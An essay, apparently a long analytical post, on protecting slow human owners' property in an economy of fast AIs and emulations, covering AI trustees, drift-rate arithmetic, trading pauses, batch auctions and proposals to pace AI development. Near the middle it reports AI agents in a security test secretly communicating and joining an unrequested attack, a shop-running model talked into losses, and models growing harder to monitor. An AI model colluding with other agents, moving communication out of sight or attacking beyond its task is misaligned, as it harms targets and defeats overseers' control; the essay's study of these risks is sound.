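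Assadi doesn't think "AIs against humans" is an obvious dividing line, since most alliances would probably include both. He expects it to become obvious if humans keep AIs as slaves, which is one of his reasons for giving AIs rights. But speed could also divide agents. Fast agents would deal mainly with each other, and anyone who takes a month to answer a letter would be an outsider. Slow em retirees would then be on the same side as humans, as Hanson hopes, but that side would be the weaker one.

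A single AI that suddenly overtook the rest of the world would not need any norms. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own programs without extra computers, at 5% to 10%. He expects AIs to enter the economy gradually instead, and to acquire so much property under existing law that they would lose too much by undermining it. He compares human owners to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who is safe from Amazon even though he doesn't understand its business. Even so, he told AXRP that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be about 5% to 10% if governments followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

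"Gradually" could refer to subjective time or human time. Kilo-ems could spend a subjective century working their way into human markets and acquiring land and shares, but only five weeks would pass for humans, which is close to the sudden encounter that Assadi considers most dangerous. His argument depends mainly on what the fast agents stand to lose, so a subjective century might be enough. But human courts and legislatures would have only those five weeks to bring the newcomers under the same law.

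### Takings too small to frighten anyone

A small seizure might not alarm every owner, as a total one would. Assadi told AXRP that before Jackson, Thomas Jefferson's policy was to get Native Americans to take up modern farming, so that they would need much less land and the government could acquire the rest, perhaps 90%, through half-forced sales. He called the plan economically rational but did not claim it was just. He also expects some people to lose property in future wars and revolutions, even if his proposal succeeds.

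Agents' fear of losing their own property next therefore protects human owners mainly against losing everything at once. Agents who would never cancel all human titles might still agree to a special tax on absent owners, especially if they were confident it would never apply to them. At k = 1,000, a tax of 1% per subjective year would leave an owner with about 18% of her starting wealth after a calendar year, even if her investments doubled every month.

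## Trustees, delays and other protections for slow owners

A human owner couldn't follow a debate about a tax on absent owners if the legislators thought a thousand times faster than she did. An AI trustee with a legal duty to act for her could read every draft of the bill, lobby against it, vote her shares, renegotiate her leases and sue. That would deal with her slow reactions, but she would depend on the trustee for everything she owned.

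### Leaving competition to AI trustees

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes the general case for this kind of delegation in *Decoupling deliberation from competition*. He uses "deliberation" to mean people working out what they want by thinking, learning about the world and settling their disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He expects AI to make competition faster and more complicated, and he fears that people who have to keep up will never get to deliberate properly.

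People could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt any economic development that might give somebody an advantage later. Christiano would rather let competition continue and have AIs do the competing. Suppose Alice and Bob both own land. Their AIs rent out the land, invest the income and keep trespassers off, while Alice and Bob spend decades deciding what to do with their wealth and then tell their AIs. If the AIs are competent enough, neither owner loses anything by thinking slowly.

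A competent AI trustee here means one that is about as good as everyone else's AI. If it can copy the most profitable strategy in the market, it should keep its owner's share of the economy roughly constant, provided the best investments are open to the owner. But founders can refuse to sell, so many of those investments may be closed.

Christiano describes several ways the plan could fail. If the AIs that compete best have goals of their own, Alice must either lose to Bob or empower an AI that will later compete with her. Bob's AI might also persuade Alice to want something that suits Bob. And if they negotiate slowly while their AIs compete quickly, they may find out who has won before they agree on how to treat each other, even though both would have accepted generous terms while neither knew the result.

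Humans would be in a similar position. At k = 1,000, a treaty that takes humans six months to negotiate takes 500 subjective years for the fast minds, who could become far stronger in that time. Humans would do better to settle the terms before there are many fast minds.

In a discussion below the post, Christiano says he typically pictures decoupling with secure property rights and a high quality of life for everyone. The proposal therefore covers what slow owners could do if their property were safe, and leaves the job of keeping it safe to the trustees.

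An AI trustee may not cost much. The AI agents that translated the program Bun cost about $234 each per day, so an agent working all year would cost around $86,000. A thousand owners could share it for $86 each a year. Sharing works well for lobbying and lawsuits that benefit all the owners, but less well when one of them has to bargain over her own lease.

### How loyal a trustee has to be

Let h be the chance per subjective year that a trustee drifts from its owner's purposes. For a 90% chance that it stays loyal through one calendar year at k = 1,000,

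exp(−1,000h) = 0.9

which gives h = 0.0105%, or one chance in 9,500 per subjective year.

| Calendar time | Subjective time at k = 1,000 | Highest yearly chance of drift that leaves a 90% chance of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 82 years | 0.13% |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 0.01% |
| 10 years | 10,000 years | 0.001% |
| 50 years | 50,000 years | 0.0002% |

Cistercian abbeys before 1500 were the safest institutions in the historical record, and even they closed at a rate of about 0.03% a year. A trustee that failed at that rate per year of the fast economy's time would have a 76% chance of lasting one calendar year. This estimate is too optimistic because it counts only closures, not institutions that drifted from their purpose.

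Unlike a monk, a software trustee could be restored from its original copy every subjective year and given notes on what had happened since the copy was made. This would keep changes in its character from building up, although the notes could still mislead it. But an opponent who got hold of the same copy could test a million different lies on it in private, and a lie that worked would work again after every reset.

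Several trustees could also watch each other. Suppose an owner has three, each with a 0.5% chance of drifting per subjective year, and if one drifts, the other two replace it before the next subjective year begins. She loses control only if at least two drift in the same subjective year, which has about a 0.0075% chance. Her chance of keeping control for the whole calendar year is then 93%, compared with less than 1% if she had only one trustee. If a tenth of each trustee's risk comes from something that corrupts all three at once, such as a faulty update, her chance falls to 57%.

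### The loyalty of present AI agents

Nobody knows the value of h for any AI agent. Showing that it is as low as 0.01% would take about 30,000 subjective years of tests without a failure. Thirty thousand copies could complete those tests by running for one subjective year each, but they would miss any drift that only starts after a century.

Today's AI agents usually work for hours or days, so they provide limited evidence about how an AI trustee would perform over centuries. In 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold some goods for less than it had paid. Newer models are more capable, but the way the shop lost money is still relevant because a trustee would deal mostly with people who wanted something from it.

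The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is more worrying. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a security test but found an unauthorised way to communicate, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*. Around 700 joined the attack, although nobody had told them to attack those targets, and some helped the group by running experiments that hurt their own chances. Three trustees that behaved like this would protect each other instead of the owner, and the calculation for independent trustees would no longer apply. This was one incident in a test with an automatic scorer, so we can't infer from it how often agents would collude in ordinary work.

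A better trustee may also be harder to check. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company's models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

### Paying later generations to keep old loyalties

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, a response to the philosopher David Chalmers on Overcoming Bias, Hanson recommends strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. Older generations could use these to save for themselves and to pay younger ones "to preserve old loyalties". For example, an owner might leave money to a guild of trustees on condition that each new member swears to protect human titles. Chalmers had considered building AIs so that we could prove that they, and every AI they built, had good values. Hanson thinks contracts are easier and safer, and that later generations would hesitate to break them because so much else depends on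 contract law.

In the longer version of his reply, Hanson says that interest gives older generations enormous sums to pay with. That is true at human speed, where money growing at 5% a year multiplies 131-fold in a century, as Franklin calculated. But at k = 1,000, in an economy that doubles every month, money grows only 2.3-fold in a subjective century. The first month's growth on $100,000 comes to about $1,200 per subjective year. If an em costs $100 a year to run at human speed, as Alexander imagines, that would support twelve ems. An owner could have a few loyal servants for that money, but not much influence over a civilisation.

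A court must also be able to check what the money buys. It can confirm that a guild's members swore an oath, but it can't easily tell whether they meant it. The outside abbots of the French monasteries collected the income and neglected their duties. Hanson himself notes that current law enforces few such bequests, because people dislike being ruled by the dead.

Commenters on Overcoming Bias asked why future voters would enforce these contracts, when earlier reformers had abolished feudal dues and church bequests. Another pointed out that a little hyperinflation could wipe out all the old wealth. One preferred to give every human a legal right to food, water, air and shelter, enforced by a single government. Such a right would at least help people who own nothing, and it should get cheaper to provide as the economy grows. Someone replied that there would be no backup if that government failed.

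### Speeding up the owner

An owner could avoid trusting a stranger by having her own brain emulated and running the copy fast. If emulation became possible, cost would not be the main obstacle. At Alexander's figure of $100 a year for an emulation running at human speed, one running a thousand times faster would cost $100,000 a year. An owner with $100,000 would spend about 8% of the first month's growth in her wealth on this if the economy doubles monthly, but all of the first year's growth if it doubles yearly.

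The copy would start with her memories and wishes, then live through 2.7 years every day. If she was forty when it was made, after fifteen days it would have lived longer apart from her than she had lived before the copying. By then it may have friends, debts and political opinions she doesn't know about. Even if it remembered her fondly, it might think that she shouldn't own so much.

She could instead use each copy for one subjective year, about nine hours of calendar time, and then start a fresh one from the original scan. The scan would stay a good likeness of her because she ages only one year per calendar year. Each new copy would have to learn the job from its predecessors' notes, which would eventually cover centuries. A copy that went wrong could do damage for up to nine hours before the next one took over and could report it.

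About a thousand copies would finish their shifts each year. If she planned to delete them, each would know on its last day that it had nothing to lose by stealing. If she let them retire at human speed on money from her fund, they would share her interest in protecting it. After a year, the retired copies would together cost as much to run as the working one.

The law would also have to treat the copies as her agents. If every copy counted as the owner, she would have a thousand co-owners by the end of the year. If the scan destroyed her brain, as early methods might, there would be no slow original left for the copy to represent.

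### Trading pauses and batch auctions

Delays slow the fast party down by limiting hard-to-undo actions during the pause. Fast minds can still use that time to think. A fifteen-minute pause gives a kilo-em, a brain emulation running a thousand times faster than a human, about ten subjective days to plan.

The strongest evidence for trading pauses is still the five-second stop of May 2010, after which futures prices began to recover. Later pauses had mixed results. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, American share trading stopped for fifteen minutes on four days. The market continued to work, but on two of those days prices fell much further after the pause. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016 and dropped it within a week. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the rule could halt trading, which helped to trigger the halt. Pauses seem to work best against a mechanical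 fault or a brief shortage of buyers. They do little when investors have good reasons to sell, and investors who expect a pause may sell sooner.

Another approach removes the advantage of being slightly faster. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second. The exchange collects the orders that arrive in each interval, finds the price at which supply meets demand, and makes every trade at that price.

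Suppose news raises the value of a share from $100 to $101 while a slow owner still has an offer to sell at $100. In an ordinary market, the fastest trader buys her share and gains a dollar. In a batch auction, many fast traders see the news in the same interval and bid against each other. Their bids push the price up towards $101, and she receives that price.

In their 2013 draft, Budish and colleagues used exchange data to show that related prices which move together on a human timescale stop doing so over very short intervals. These gaps let the quickest trader make an easy profit, so firms spend heavily on speed. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, gives the example of a $300 million private cable project from 2010 that saved a few thousandths of a second between Chicago and the New York area. Budish and colleagues also told American regulators that they predicted, from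 their theory, that matching orders in batches instead of continuously would make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be waiting at each price. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds for years, then switched to continuous trading in 2020.

A tenth of a second feels like 100 seconds to a kilo-em, so auctions held that often would be useful among fast traders. A human who wanted to react to the news herself would need something like a daily auction, and a kilo-em would then wait what feels like 2.7 years between trades. Even then, the fast traders would have thought about their bids for years, compared with her one evening. She would still get a fair price if enough of them competed for what she was selling.

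### Waiting periods and their price

A waiting period would let a new property rule take effect only after, say, thirty calendar days. Owners could use that time to object, sue or move their property. An owner could also set up a delay privately by telling her bank not to let a trustee move more than 1% of her remaining fund per day without her consent. If she needed twenty days to discover a theft, she would lose at most 18%. But the trustee would also need 69 days to move half the fund out of danger.

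Advance notice of a bad rule doesn't protect an owner from its effect on prices. If a legislature announces a heavy tax on human-owned land, fast buyers will lower their bids within seconds, and the owner can only sell at the new price. A waiting period helps if somebody can still stop the law or if the property can be moved. As with entrenched clauses, legislators may be able to repeal the waiting period first, or avoid it by calling the new rule a clarification of an old one.

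A halt to all investment would cost much more. The table shows how far a place that stopped growing throughout the halt would fall behind an otherwise identical neighbour.

| Length of halt | Subjective time at k = 1,000 | Shortfall, economy doubling monthly | Shortfall, economy doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 days | 0.02% | 0.002% |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1 week | 19 years | 15% | 1% |
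| 30 days | 82 years | 50% | 6% |
| 90 days | 246 years | 87% | 16% |

In an economy that doubles every month, a place that halts for thirty days ends up half the size of a neighbour that started out equal and kept growing. If it halted for thirty days every year, it would be a quarter of its neighbour's size after two years. Investors would leave, and the human owners the halt was meant to protect would hold a shrinking share of the world economy. A thirty-day wait for new property rules would do far less harm, because factories could keep growing under the old rules. It would mainly hurt businesses that needed a new rule quickly.

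### Spreading claims

An owner who divides her property among several jurisdictions is less likely to lose everything at once, although the average fraction that survives is no higher. Avoiding a total loss matters a lot in a fast economy, because even a small remainder can soon grow back to the original sum.

Holding claims in more jurisdictions soon stops helping if some dangers affect all of them. With a hazard of 0.5% per subjective year, a tenth of which speeds up with the fast minds (φ = 0.1), each claim has a 39% chance of failing within a calendar year. If a quarter of that hazard comes from events that cancel every claim, such as a world war or an agreement among governments, an owner with claims in three jurisdictions has a 14% chance of losing everything that year. Ten jurisdictions would reduce that to 12%, and a hundred would reduce it no further. She would also have to pay for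 lawyers and trustees in each one.

Holding several kinds of assets protects owners against dangers that affect only some of them. Inflation erodes the value of bonds but not land, and land reform doesn't affect foreign shares. But diversification wouldn't protect against a law aimed at human owners as such, because it would apply to everything they own.

Owners might protect themselves better by mixing their property with that of fast agents. Hanson advised people in 2010 to make the line between humans and robots less noticeable compared with other divisions. If humans, retired ems and working AIs all hold the same class of shares in the same funds, a tax on the funds hurts them all. This protection fails if the government looks up who owns the shares and taxes only the humans, much as Nazi officials classified firms by whether their owners were Jewish.

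### Slowing the transition itself

All of these arrangements would be easier to set up before fast minds existed. The 2026 proposals to slow AI development are meant to prevent accidents and misuse, but they could also give people time to make these arrangements. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, likens political institutions to Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello while an army cuts down his forest.

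In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the means to slow down later. The letter didn't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

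Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their systems safer. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that evaluators let outsiders check what a company does, but that slowing progress depended on other people.

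OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's state-run *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back, as the blogger Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The companies have since slowed a little on their own. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei set out principles for a law, including a speed limit to stop AIs from building their successors without human involvement. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Amodei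 wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders can verify little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company decides for itself what counts as exempt safety work. The evaluator METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of the company's own use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators haven't received the full access the companies promised.

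A company that slows down alone faces the same problem as a place that halts investment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It also reports that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. An earlier proposal, Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, has each lab commit to a speed limit but lets it break that limit to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. In a close race, some lab could nearly always claim that exception.

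At today's speeds, the 14-day wait would slow AI development only slightly. If a lab produced a new frontier model every three months, the wait would add at most 15% to the cycle, while METR estimates that progress has doubled in speed. Because the wait is fixed in calendar time, it would slow development much more as AI research sped up. If AIs did the same three months of work at k = 1,000, and computing power didn't limit them, each new model would take about two hours. The wait would then take up nearly the whole cycle, and a rival that ignored it could build about 150 generations of models in those 14 days.
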